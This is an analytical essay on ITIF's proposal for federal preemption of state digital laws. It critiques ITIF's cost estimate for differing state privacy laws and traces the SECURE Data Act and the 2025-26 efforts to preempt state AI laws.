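# ITIF's Proposal for a US Digital Single Market Through Federal Preemption

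## What the report proposes and the law behind it

In February 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, DC, published *How Congress Can Foster a Digital Single Market in America*, by its policy analyst Ash Johnson. Johnson asks Congress to replace differing state laws on privacy and nine other digital subjects with uniform federal rules. The goal is a digital single market, a national market for digital goods and services with the same rules in every state. Johnson calls the current mix of state laws a "patchwork," a common term among critics of state regulation.

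ITIF, founded in 2006, describes itself as nonprofit and nonpartisan. It believes that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that companies should usually compete under relatively few restrictions. Companies, charitable foundations and individuals fund it. As of July 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and the network operators AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. Many of these companies would spend less on compliance if Congress adopted ITIF's proposals. That is a reason to check the report's facts carefully, and some do need correcting, but it does not show that the argument is wrong. Some of the proposals would also burden donors. For example, a federal right to repair would require device makers such as Apple and Samsung to supply independent shops with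 parts, tools and repair information.

The 2024 report builds on ITIF's *The Case for a U.S. Digital Single Market*, which Alan McQuinn and Daniel Castro wrote in 2019. They wanted the states to try to make their rules consistent first, through interstate compacts or by recognizing one another's licenses. Congress would act where the states could not agree, or where a national rule was easier, as on privacy. They wrote that, in theory, it should not matter who sets the rules as long as the result is consistent. Johnson drops two of their case studies, money transmission and telehealth, adds subjects such as children's online safety and right to repair, and turns to Congress first in nearly every area.

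### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and its Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state or local law on the same matter. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for Congress, sets out the forms of preemption that the Supreme Court recognizes.

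Express preemption occurs when a federal statute explicitly bars states from acting. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, for instance, begins "No State or political subdivision thereof may impose" and then lists the forbidden taxes. Field preemption occurs when federal regulation of a subject is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts infer there is no room for state rules, as with nuclear safety. Conflict preemption occurs when it is impossible to obey both federal and state law, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress wanted. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a state-law claim that a car without an airbag was defective, because federal safety rules had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint and a duty to install airbags would have removed that choice.

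Federal laws also differ in how much they leave to the states. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, is a floor, and many states have added their own health privacy rules. A federal ceiling bars states from going further. The Copyright Act of 1976 is close to a pure ceiling because it displaced state laws that grant rights equivalent to federal copyright, so a state cannot offer authors a more generous version. McQuinn and Castro asked for federal law that is both a floor and a ceiling, and Johnson asks Congress to "fully preempt" state and local regulation of the digital economy. Such a law would have to be explicit, because courts have at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' ordinary powers unless its purpose is "clear and manifest", although Adkins and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has applied this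 presumption inconsistently.

### The argument for uniform rules

Johnson begins by arguing that the Internet crosses state borders, so a question that affects Americans wherever they live calls for a national answer. A business with customers in many states can also follow one set of federal rules more cheaply than fifty sets of state rules. ITIF estimated in 2022 that fifty different privacy laws would impose out-of-state costs of $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Johnson also sees no practical reason why people's rights online should depend on where they live. Interest groups would benefit too, because they could argue a case once in Congress instead of in every state capital, which many of them cannot afford.

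Johnson's last argument is political. After the 2022 elections, one party controlled the governorship and both legislative chambers in 39 states. The federal government has more often been divided between the parties, and a divided Congress has to compromise. Johnson expects laws made through compromise to balance both parties' aims and to last.

The arguments about borders, cost, equal rights and cheaper lobbying support a single rule, whether strict or lenient. Only the argument about compromise concerns what the rule would contain, and it is probably the weakest of the five. Political division also helps explain why Congress passes so little. Johnson counts twelve states that enacted comprehensive privacy laws before Congress had voted on one. Nor is government always divided, since Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress from January 2025.

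In 2015 the European Union began a program to harmonize its members' digital laws. ITIF admires the aim, and McQuinn and Castro praised Europe's single payment system and its single standard for data breach notices. But both ITIF papers reject much of what the EU made uniform. The 2019 paper objects that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, restricts flows of data out of Europe and could limit some uses of AI by giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Johnson calls the EU's digital rules burdensome and warns the United States not to copy them. ITIF wants light regulation as well as uniformity, and Congress could deliver uniform rules that are still burdensome. The report's closing recommendation on privacy accordingly specifies a "light-touch approach".

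### Ten areas and several instruments

The report covers ten policy areas. The table shows state law as Johnson described it in February 2024 and what ITIF wants in its place.

| Area | State law in early 2024 | What ITIF asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | Comprehensive laws in 12 states | One federal law that replaces them |
| Data breach notification | Laws in all 50 states, with differing definitions and duties | Replacement by the same federal law |
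| Children's online safety | A design code in California; age checks in several states; lawsuits against many of these laws | A moratorium on state laws, then a federal law |
| Content moderation | Florida and Texas laws, both before the Supreme Court | No recommendation |
| Digital taxes | Differing taxes on online sales and digital goods | A wider federal ban on some taxes; voluntary coordination on sales tax |
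| E-commerce | Differing rules on alcohol delivery, eyeglass prescriptions, pet medicines and blockchain signatures | Uniform rules from federal agencies; legal recognition of blockchain signatures |
| Right to repair electronics | Laws in California, Minnesota and New York | A federal standard that replaces them |
| Right of publicity (control over commercial use of one's identity) | Laws in 25 states | A federal right, with room for fair use; a federal ban on nonconsensual pornography |
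| Net neutrality (equal treatment of online traffic by Internet providers) | Laws in California and at least six other states | A federal law that does not treat providers as common carriers |
| Digital identification | Mobile driver's licenses in 12 states | A federal framework and grants to states |

Content moderation is the only issue on which Johnson proposes nothing further. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability for what their users post, already preempts conflicting state laws. The report's two lists of recommendations differ. The opening list has 12 items and omits net neutrality, as does the list in ITIF's press release. The closing list includes net neutrality and has 13 items, counting the advice to the states.

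ITIF proposes different methods for different areas. For privacy, it wants one federal statute to fully replace the states' comprehensive privacy laws, breach notification laws and narrower laws on particular technologies. Where Congress has no agreed text, a bipartisan U.S. Digital Single Market Commission would draft preemptive legislation, starting with e-commerce, digital taxes and children's online safety.

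On children's safety, ITIF wants Congress to pass a moratorium, a temporary ban on state legislation, without waiting for the commission. The short version of ITIF's proposal adds a five-year sunset clause, so the ban would lapse if Congress had not enacted a federal law on the commission's advice. During those years, states could not add protections, and Congress would not have to add any either. For sales tax, ITIF does not ask for preemption but wants every state to join the Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, a voluntary pact on common definitions and simpler rates. Twenty-four states had joined when McQuinn and Castro wrote in 2019, and the number was the same when Johnson wrote.

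Johnson would still have state attorneys general enforce the federal privacy and breach notification rules, alongside the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency. Under the 2019 paper's proposal, federal regulators could take over shared cases to prevent duplicate or inconsistent actions.

AI is not one of the ten areas, and the report contains no plan for regulating AI as such. The proposal for preemption mentions it only once, where Johnson lists "AI and biometric privacy laws" among the state laws that a federal privacy statute should displace. The phrase probably refers to privacy laws about AI rather than all state AI laws, because the discussion behind it concerns privacy laws aimed at specific technologies. In that discussion, Johnson remarks that states were only beginning to legislate on AI and that such laws could raise costs and hold back innovation.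 Elsewhere, Johnson asks for federal research money for AI software that estimates a user's age, and discusses deepfakes, which are AI-generated images, video or audio of things that people never did or said.

### The Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent

The report's best precedent is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. The Act imposed a three-year moratorium on taxes on Internet access, such as a tax on a customer's monthly payment to a provider, with an exception for states that already had them. It also barred "multiple" taxes, where two states tax the same online transaction without crediting each other's tax, and "discriminatory" taxes, such as a higher tax on a book bought online than in a shop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act*, written for members of Congress in 2016, Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent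 in February of that year. The exception for older taxes ended in June 2020.

The 1998 Act also resembles ITIF's plan in a way Johnson doesn't mention, which is that it created a commission. Its 19 members came from the federal government, the states and localities, and business and consumer groups. It had 18 months to report and could recommend only what two-thirds of its members supported. ITIF does not specify who would sit on its own commission or what majority it would need to make a recommendation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act and Federal Preemption* (2021), the Senate's report on the 1998 bill presented the moratorium as a way to "facilitate the development of a fair and uniform taxing scheme". Congress kept renewing the moratorium and never enacted such a scheme. A sunset clause in a ban on state children's safety laws would therefore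 guarantee little, since a later Congress could extend the ban without writing the rules meant to follow it.

It is harder to tell whether the Act achieved its purpose. Johnson notes that online shopping flourished after 1998, but it might well have done so anyway. In its 2016 study, the Congressional Research Service judged that the ban probably helped some poorer people afford Internet access, while wasting money on the many customers who would have paid the tax. It cited an estimate that states and localities could forgo up to $6.5 billion a year. Slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) cite a study by Congress's audit office that found no significant difference in broadband adoption between states that taxed access and states that did not. State legislatures have an interest in that revenue, but the finding came from the auditors.

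Johnson describes two gaps in the Act, neither quite accurately. The first, according to Johnson, is that the ban doesn't cover Internet access on phones and tablets, because wireless service did not exist in 1998. But the Act's definition of the Internet covers communication "by wire or radio", and its definition of Internet access names no technology. The Multistate Tax Commission's *White Paper Section on Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2026), a draft from an association of state tax authorities, reports a 2026 Missouri appeals court decision involving AT&T Wireless, in which the court accepted historical usage patterns as enough to separate charges for Internet access from taxable charges. States tax wireless service heavily, but the taxes the ban doesn't cover fall mainly on voice calls.

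The Act already partly closes the other supposed gap, that states may freely tax downloads and streams at different rates from their physical counterparts. The Multistate Tax Commission explains that a state would break the law if it taxed a digital good sold online and exempted the same good on a disc. But the Act compares online sales only with sales of "similar" things by other means. An Illinois court held that streaming is not similar to jukeboxes and pinball machines, and a California court held in 2025 that it is not similar to DVD rental. A Louisiana tax board, however, found Apple Music similar to satellite radio. No federal agency can settle the matter, and a state court's ruling may bind only its own state. This is awkward for ITIF's larger case, because a single federal statute has produced answers that vary by state. A digital single market would need an agency or a federal court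 to interpret its laws uniformly.

Bans of this type may also be unconstitutional. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that forbade states to authorize sports betting, holding that Congress may not give orders to state legislatures. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), writing about that year's proposed moratorium on state AI laws, reads the decision as requiring Congress to regulate private actors in a field before barring states from legislating there. The Congressional Research Service presents both this broad reading and a narrower one, under which a ban is valid if it gives private parties a right to be free of certain state laws. The tax ban could survive under the narrower reading, and perhaps ITIF's moratorium on children's safety laws could too. Johnson's proposal to require states to issue electronic identification looks more vulnerable because it directly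 orders state governments to act. Offering states grants on the condition that they issue it would be legally safer.

### Electronic signatures and uniformity without preemption

The report wrongly states that Congress passed the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) in 1999. The UETA, under which a contract or signature is not invalid merely because it is electronic, is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for state legislatures to adopt. The U.S. Code describes it as that body's recommendation to the states, and McQuinn and Castro correctly described its origin in 2019. The error matters because Johnson asks Congress to "update the UETA" to cover blockchain signatures, but Congress can amend only its own statute on the subject, the ESIGN Act of 2000.

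The actual history is also evidence against the idea that uniformity must come from Washington. DLA Piper's *With Illinois's adoption of UETA, United States near full adoption* (2021) reports that Illinois became the 49th state to adopt the model law in June 2021, leaving only New York with its own statute. But reaching that point took 22 years, and the state versions are not identical; California's has a much longer list of exemptions.

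The states had some help from Congress. The ESIGN Act made electronic signatures valid nationwide, and its supporters presented it as a stopgap until the states had considered the UETA, a model state law. The act's main rules are a default that a state may replace by adopting the official text of the UETA, with nearly the same result. The sales tax agreement has no comparable federal default and requires states to give up some control over revenue, which may be why it stalled at 24 members. McQuinn and Castro recommended combining interstate agreements with a federal backstop, but little of that approach remains in the 2024 report.

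### Intimate deepfakes, net neutrality and age verification since 2024

Intimate deepfakes are the issue on which Congress has come closest to what ITIF wants. When Johnson wrote, 48 states had laws against nonconsensual pornography and 16 had laws on deepfakes, but no federal criminal law covered either. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and had until May 2026 to set up a process for doing so. The Act leaves the state laws in place.

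Federal legislation on the broader right of publicity has made less progress. In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft AI bill. According to the National Law Review, it would largely preempt state laws on digital replicas of people and leave enforcement to the FTC and the states.

The United States no longer has a single net neutrality rule. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, restored its national rules in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025, holding that the agency lacked the authority to impose them. State laws such as California's remained in effect. Another appeals court had already ruled in 2019 that the FCC could not preempt such laws wholesale, so only Congress can now set the uniform rule ITIF wants.

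The same has happened with age verification. Johnson listed a challenge to a Texas law as pending. The Supreme Court decided that case, *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, in June 2025 and upheld the state's requirement that websites with a large share of sexual material check that visitors are adults. The ruling strengthens the legal basis for similar pornography laws in other states, but it does not settle whether states can require age checks on social media, where most of the content is lawful for minors. A federal standard was still a possibility in the spring of 2026, when Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) advised companies to watch whether Congress would use Blackburn's draft to pass a package that included child safety.

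## How the cost of differing state privacy laws was estimated

The 2024 report's main cost figure, $98 billion to $112 billion a year, comes from an earlier ITIF study, *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* (Castro, Dascoli and Diebold 2022). The study estimated how much businesses would lose because of other states' privacy laws if all fifty states passed their own. These out-of-state costs would exceed $1 trillion over ten years, and businesses with fewer than 50 workers would bear $20 billion to $23 billion of the annual total. TechNet, a technology industry group, helped pay for the study, though ITIF says it kept full editorial independence.

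The authors scored how restrictive each state's laws were, looked for a statistical link between the scores and business earnings, and applied that link to a hypothetical future. They could not add up what companies were spending because only California, Virginia and Colorado had comprehensive privacy laws at the time.

### Scoring the states

Castro and colleagues listed the privacy laws that states passed from 2003 to 2021 and marked the restrictions in each. Their text mentions 15 kinds of restriction, but their appendix lists 16, including a right to delete one's data, a right to opt out, mandatory risk assessments and rules on data breaches. Each restriction adds one point. They concede that some cost far more than others, but say they left out weights to keep the method simple.

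This produces some odd scores. Most of the laws on the list deal only with data breaches. Connecticut gets one point for a task force on consumer privacy, the same as it would get for a right to deletion. Virginia's 2021 law scores higher (12) than the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 (10), even though the authors call the CCPA the most sweeping state privacy law in the country.

Businesses also sell to people in other states, so each state's score includes a fraction of every other state's restrictions. The fraction, or weight, is the average of the other state's shares of three national industries: consumer products, consumer finance and advertising. If r is a state's number of restrictions and d is its weight, the score of state x is:

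score(x) = r(x) + the sum of d(j) × r(j) over every other state j

Take an invented country with three states:

| State | Own restrictions (r) | Weight (d) | Added from other states | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Birch | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.2 | 10.2 |
| Cedar | 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.2 | 9.2 |

Cedar has hardly regulated, yet its score is not far below Alder's, and more than three-quarters of that score comes from its neighbors' laws.

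### From scores to dollars

The next step adjusts for industry. Insurers and retailers use more consumer data than farms and mines do, so the authors multiplied each state's score by the industry's "data intensity", the natural logarithm of its software spending per worker in 2013. They then compared the resulting index with gross operating surplus, roughly an industry's earnings after it has paid its suppliers and workers. Their regression has this form:

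ln(earnings) = constant + b × index + c × state GDP + year effect + industry effect + error

The year effects control for national shocks such as recessions, and the industry effects control for lasting differences between industries such as banking and farming. The estimate of b from 3,984 observations was −0.00389, so a one-point rise in the index goes with a 0.39 percent fall in earnings. The calculation counts each extra restriction as one point. The CCPA's ten restrictions would therefore cost California 3.9 percent of its $1.19 trillion in private earnings, or $46 billion a year. Businesses elsewhere would lose another $32 billion, for a total of $78 billion. But one restriction equals one point only in an industry whose data intensity is exactly 1, so this calculation leaves out the adjustment for industry.

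For the fifty-state scenario, ITIF assumed that states would pass privacy laws over 15 years, at the same pace as they had passed breach notification laws. California, Colorado and Virginia would have ten restrictions each, eight other states four, and the remaining 39 two. Florida, for example, would lose $3.3 billion a year to its own law and $6.2 billion to other states' laws. Once 32 states had laws, out-of-state costs nationwide would be $98 billion a year and in-state costs $112 billion. Once all fifty had laws, these would rise to $112 billion and $127 billion, respectively.

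The range of $98 billion to $112 billion covers two dates in one scenario and is not a margin of error. The regression's standard error implies a much wider range. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in earnings per point is about 0.16 to 0.61 percent, which would put the $112 billion figure anywhere from $47 billion to $177 billion, even if the rest of the model were right. The ten-year total is also on the high side, because it passes $1 trillion in the first decade only if businesses lose the full $98 billion in each of the first five years, before all 32 states have acted.

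The rest of the model is also questionable. The regression has no state effects, so it cannot separate the effects of privacy laws from those of other lasting differences between states. For instance, if a heavily regulated state has low earnings for its size because of high wages, the privacy laws will appear to be the cause. The control for size may not help much, because the equation uses the logarithm of earnings but not of state GDP. Each extra dollar of GDP therefore raises predicted earnings by a fixed percentage, and the prediction for a very large economy can be too high. California has the largest economy and the most restrictions, so any such error would look like a cost of privacy law.

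A more basic problem for ITIF's argument is that the regression does not test whether out-of-state laws cost anything. It yields one coefficient for the combined score, and the authors chose the weights that determine how much of the cost counts as out-of-state. They explain that they found no public data on trade between states by industry, or on how many firms operate in several states.

ITIF also did not measure the burden on small businesses. It allocated each state's losses in proportion to payroll, which assigned about a fifth to small firms. As ITIF describes it, the CCPA covered only businesses that had over $25 million in revenue, traded in the data of more than 50,000 Californians, or made over half their revenue from selling data. A corner shop that met none of these criteria would have no compliance costs, though it might lose something if online advertising became less effective.

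### Identical laws, a federal law and benefits

The model treats identical laws as if they conflicted. Suppose Alder and Birch repealed their own laws and copied Cedar's word for word. Cedar's score would be 2 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.8, and nearly half of its costs would still count as out-of-state, even though a firm that complied with Cedar's law would already have done most of what the other two required. If all fifty states passed the same law, a small state's score would be almost twice what it would be under a single law with the same text. Fifty identical laws probably would cost somewhat more than one, since fifty attorneys general could interpret them differently, but the model doesn't measure how much more.

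The study also never subtracts the cost of a federal law, although the headline of ITIF's press release warns that state laws could cost $1 trillion more than one federal law would. The model's in-state costs in the fifty-state scenario suggest that one restriction, applied nationwide, costs about $31 billion a year. The headline is right if the federal law has about four restrictions and so costs $127 billion a year, as much as the states' laws cost within their own borders. A federal law with eight restrictions would cost about as much as the whole patchwork, $239 billion a year. A national copy of the CCPA, which has ten, would cost about $310 billion, more than the patchwork.

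The estimate omits the benefits of state privacy laws because it covers only business earnings. This matters little if Congress replaces the state laws with an equally protective federal law, since consumers would be as well off. If the federal law is weaker, the comparison should include the lost protection. The estimate also wrongly equates lost earnings with lost GDP. A company that hires a privacy officer turns some of its profit into wages, and GDP includes both.

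### ITIF's other estimates

Castro and colleagues cite California's official assessment of the CCPA as evidence that their model is accurate. Consultants prepared it for the state's attorney general in 2019 and put the cost to California at $55 billion, not far from ITIF's $46 billion. However, ITIF describes the $55 billion as an annual cost in the study but as "compliance costs", with no period given, in its press release. If it is the one-time cost of coming into compliance, it amounts to $5.5 billion a year over a decade, about an eighth of ITIF's figure. Even an annual $55 billion would be weak support, because ITIF's $46 billion is meant to include lost productivity as well as compliance. The California assessment also left out other states, so it cannot support the out-of-state figure.

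ITIF had used a different method three years earlier. McQuinn and Castro (2019), in *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law*, added up separate costs and concluded that a federal law modeled on European or Californian rules would cost $122 billion a year. That total includes about $18 billion for compliance, $33 billion from less effective advertising, and $71 billion from reduced access to data. They calculated the $71 billion by taking a McKinsey estimate of the value that wider data sharing could create, adding an allowance for other industries, and assuming that a strict law would destroy 5 percent of the total. They describe some of their figures as "back-of-the-envelope".

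They also estimated the cost of a lighter law, which would give people rights to access, move, delete and correct their data but no private right of action, the right of individuals to sue over violations. They put it at $6.5 billion a year. The 2022 method would put the cost of those four rights at about $124 billion, nineteen times as much. The gap is smaller for a national law like the CCPA, which would cost about $310 billion by the 2022 method and $122 billion by theirs, but it is still too large for both methods to be close to correct.

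McQuinn and Castro did not include the cost of conflicting state laws in their study, but it does show how much the cost of a privacy law depends on its content. By their figures, choosing the light federal law over the strict one would save about $116 billion a year, slightly more than the 2022 study's estimate of the savings from removing all out-of-state costs.

### What the state laws have in common

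Many more state privacy laws existed by June 2026. Johnson (2026), in *The State of Privacy*, compared 21 broad ones and found more agreement than disagreement. By Johnson's count, 19 define personal data as information "linked or reasonably linkable to an identified or identifiable individual", though the true number may be 18, since Johnson's own table gives Oregon a wording that also covers devices and households. All 21 laws require reasonable security and let people obtain, move and delete their data, and 19 let them correct it. Only California lets individuals sue, and only over certain data breaches.

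Johnson identifies two main areas of contention. Twelve states require businesses to honor a universal opt-out, such as a browser setting that sends every website a request not to sell the user's data. Ten states guarantee businesses time to fix a violation before they face a penalty, while in the other eleven the attorney general can decide whether to allow it.

The state laws differ, but a company can usually comply with all of them. For example, one that honors the universal opt-out everywhere breaks no law in the nine states that don't require it. Companies still bear the costs of tracking 21 statutes and their amendments, and of either running separate systems or following the strictest rule nationwide. Those costs could be large, but a model that counts every out-of-state restriction as an extra burden will exaggerate them.

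In another respect, the 2022 scenario was too low, because it gave most states two restrictions each, whereas every law in Johnson's comparison has at least four. Using the actual laws would raise the model's estimate. Johnson also now favors about eight of the restrictions on the 2022 list: the four rights over one's data, opt-outs from data use and from profiling, privacy notices and risk assessments. Under ITIF's model, a federal law with those eight would cost slightly more than the patchwork of state laws it was meant to replace. That result is hard to believe, so it is more a reason to distrust the model than to oppose the law.

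Agreement among the states also helps ITIF's case, because Congress could copy definitions and rights that states with very different politics have already accepted. But Johnson would leave out two rules found in 20 of the 21 laws. One limits the data that businesses may collect, usually to what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary", and the other restricts its use to the purposes disclosed. Johnson argues that companies often discover valuable uses for data after they collect it. The agreement among the states may not last. Connecticut tightened its limit on data collection in 2026, joining California and Maryland, and five states have ended their guaranteed periods for fixing violations.

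### The SECURE Data Act

Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a bill of roughly the kind ITIF wants, the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413), in April 2026. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, trace it to a working group that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set up in February 2025. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *U.S. House Committee Releases SECURE Data Act to Establish New Federal Privacy* (2026), the bill would cover businesses that handle the data of more than 200,000 consumers a year and have at least $25 million in revenue. It would also cover those that handle the data of 100,000 consumers and earn at least a quarter of their revenue from selling it.

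The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of some uses. Fitzgerald's *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* describes what the bill lacks. Fitzgerald testified on behalf of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that campaigns for privacy. The table combines Fitzgerald's account of the bill with Johnson's advice to Congress and count of state laws.

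| Provision | State laws with it, of 21 | ITIF's advice in June 2026 | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before use of sensitive data | 18 | Include | Included |
| Risk assessments | 18 | Include for high-risk uses | Absent |
| Limits on data collection | 20 | Omit | Only to purposes the business discloses |
| Universal opt-out | 12 | Omit | No duty; a government study within three years |
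| Guaranteed time to fix violations | 10 | Include | 45 days |
| Private right of action | 1, for data breaches | Omit | Absent |

The bill, which Johnson does not mention, follows most of this advice. The main exception is risk assessments, where it requires less of businesses than ITIF recommends.

Its broad preemption clause would displace state laws "relating to" the bill's provisions, a phrase the Supreme Court has called "deliberately expansive" in other statutes. Fitzgerald argues that the clause could reach well beyond comprehensive privacy laws, to state laws on data security, civil rights, children's online safety and AI accountability. It might also stop some pending lawsuits, such as those school districts have brought against social media companies over addictive design. The courts would decide how far the clause reaches.

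Fitzgerald mainly objects that weak rules combined with broad preemption are worse than no federal law, because they would cancel existing rights and prevent states from adding new ones. EPIC did support two earlier bipartisan bills that would have overridden some state laws, because it considered their protections largely stronger than the states' own. One of them passed the same House committee by 53 votes to 2.

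The objection is strongest for a state like Maryland, which would lose its ban on selling sensitive data. It is weaker for the more than two dozen states with no broad privacy law, whose residents would gain rights they now lack, though they could lose narrower protections. Fitzgerald also overstates the case in calling the bill weaker than the weakest state law. According to Johnson, Utah and Iowa don't give people a right to correct their data or require consent for the use of sensitive data, and the bill would do both.

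Both sides cite the similarity of the state laws. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reports that the head of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce called the bill's model "proven" at a subcommittee hearing on June 3, 2026, and said that small businesses were struggling with differing state rules. Fitzgerald agreed that most states share a framework but concluded that a strong federal floor would be enough, because few states would have reason to go beyond it. Fitzgerald also disputed that the framework is a neutral compromise, saying that technology companies drafted the original model and that groups they fund promoted it in state after state. If so, agreement among the states is weaker evidence of what the public wants than Johnson suggests, though it would still make a federal law easier to draft.

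Committee members split along party lines at the hearing, according to StateScoop's *SECURE Data Act*. At the end of August, LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

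## Attempts to override state AI laws and ITIF's position on them

The 2024 report did not include AI among its ten areas, but since May 2025 the dispute over federal preemption has mostly concerned AI. Supporters of preemption reused Johnson's arguments. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws as the way to avoid a "patchwork" that would burden startups most. They also cited the report's best precedent, the Internet Tax Freedom Act, in which Congress blocked state action without writing new rules of its own. They counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states.

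The 1998 Act is a limited precedent for the AI moratorium because it barred only a few kinds of tax, whereas the moratorium would have barred nearly every state rule aimed at AI. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, knew of no earlier measure that displaced so much state law without replacing it (Bullock 2025, *AI Federalism*).

### The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

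House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending measures. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The moratorium would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted by DLA Piper. The definition of an automated decision system probably covered ordinary credit scoring, because it included any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences a human decision.

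States could still have enforced laws with criminal penalties, and laws whose main purpose was to help companies deploy AI or to simplify permits. They could also have enforced generally applicable laws, which apply whether or not a company uses AI, as long as those laws treated AI like other systems that do a comparable job. For example, a state could have sued a lender whose software discriminated by race, but could not have ordered lenders to audit only their AI software for bias.

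Frazier and Thierer suggested that states could work within this limit by strengthening their discrimination laws for all automated decision-making systems used in lending. That advice looks risky because the moratorium explicitly covered automated decision systems. A law that also applied to human loan officers would have been safer.

The moratorium would not have replaced the state laws with federal AI rules, although Congress could still have written some. Goodwin's *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025) lists California, Colorado, Illinois, New York and Utah as states that would have lost existing AI laws. Prominent supporters of the moratorium included Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped write a much narrower proposal a year later.

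### The Senate's changes and the 99 to 1 vote

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. A plain ban on state AI laws was clearly vulnerable to that rule, and the Senate text of June 5 made the ban a condition for federal money. According to *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), states would have had to accept the ten-year moratorium to receive funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for Internet connections in poorly served areas. Maria Cantwell, of Washington, was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee.

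A later draft renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause" and tied it to $500 million in new money for AI. Senators disagreed about which states it would bind. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* reports that Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, said it bound only states that chose to take some of the new money. A critical analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website found instead that the draft would freeze payments to broadband providers until a state certified that it was complying, even if the state took none of the $500 million. On that reading, Utah, which requires businesses to disclose some uses of generative AI, would have put its existing $317 million allocation at risk.

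Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, opposed the ten-year version and planned an amendment to remove it. In late June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year pause. According to The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban*, their text exempted state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights. But according to Broadband Breakfast, the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A state law requiring chatbot companies to check users' ages would plainly burden AI, and a court would have had to decide whether the burden was undue.

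Bullock lists the exception for generally applicable laws among the changes made during this dispute, but Goodwin quotes very similar wording from the House bill in May. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which supports the deal, also treats the new exemptions as examples of generally applicable laws. If that is right, the Senate text clarified the exception more than it widened it, and the pause might still have covered a children's safety law written only for AI.

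Cantwell objected that the commerce secretary could still force unwilling states to accept the money and the pause that came with it. The deal collapsed within days, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that vote suggests, since even Cruz voted for removal, and Republicans tried again later that year.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

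On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. They had not published a text when Bullock wrote four days later, so the preemption's scope, length and exceptions were unknown. A letter to congressional leaders from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) opposed both this attempt and a proposed executive order. Congress passed the defense bill in December with provisions on military AI (Tech Policy Press, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*) but without preemption. Supporters had also failed to attach preemption to one other bill earlier that year.

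Bullock concluded from these defeats that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to pass a bill outside the budget process, and would probably have to offer some federal AI rules in exchange for their votes.

President Trump acted without Congress in December by signing Executive Order 14365. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, so this one relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funding. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose part of their broadband funds, an idea the Senate had rejected in July. The order also called for a legislative proposal, and the White House released its framework for one on March 20, 2026.

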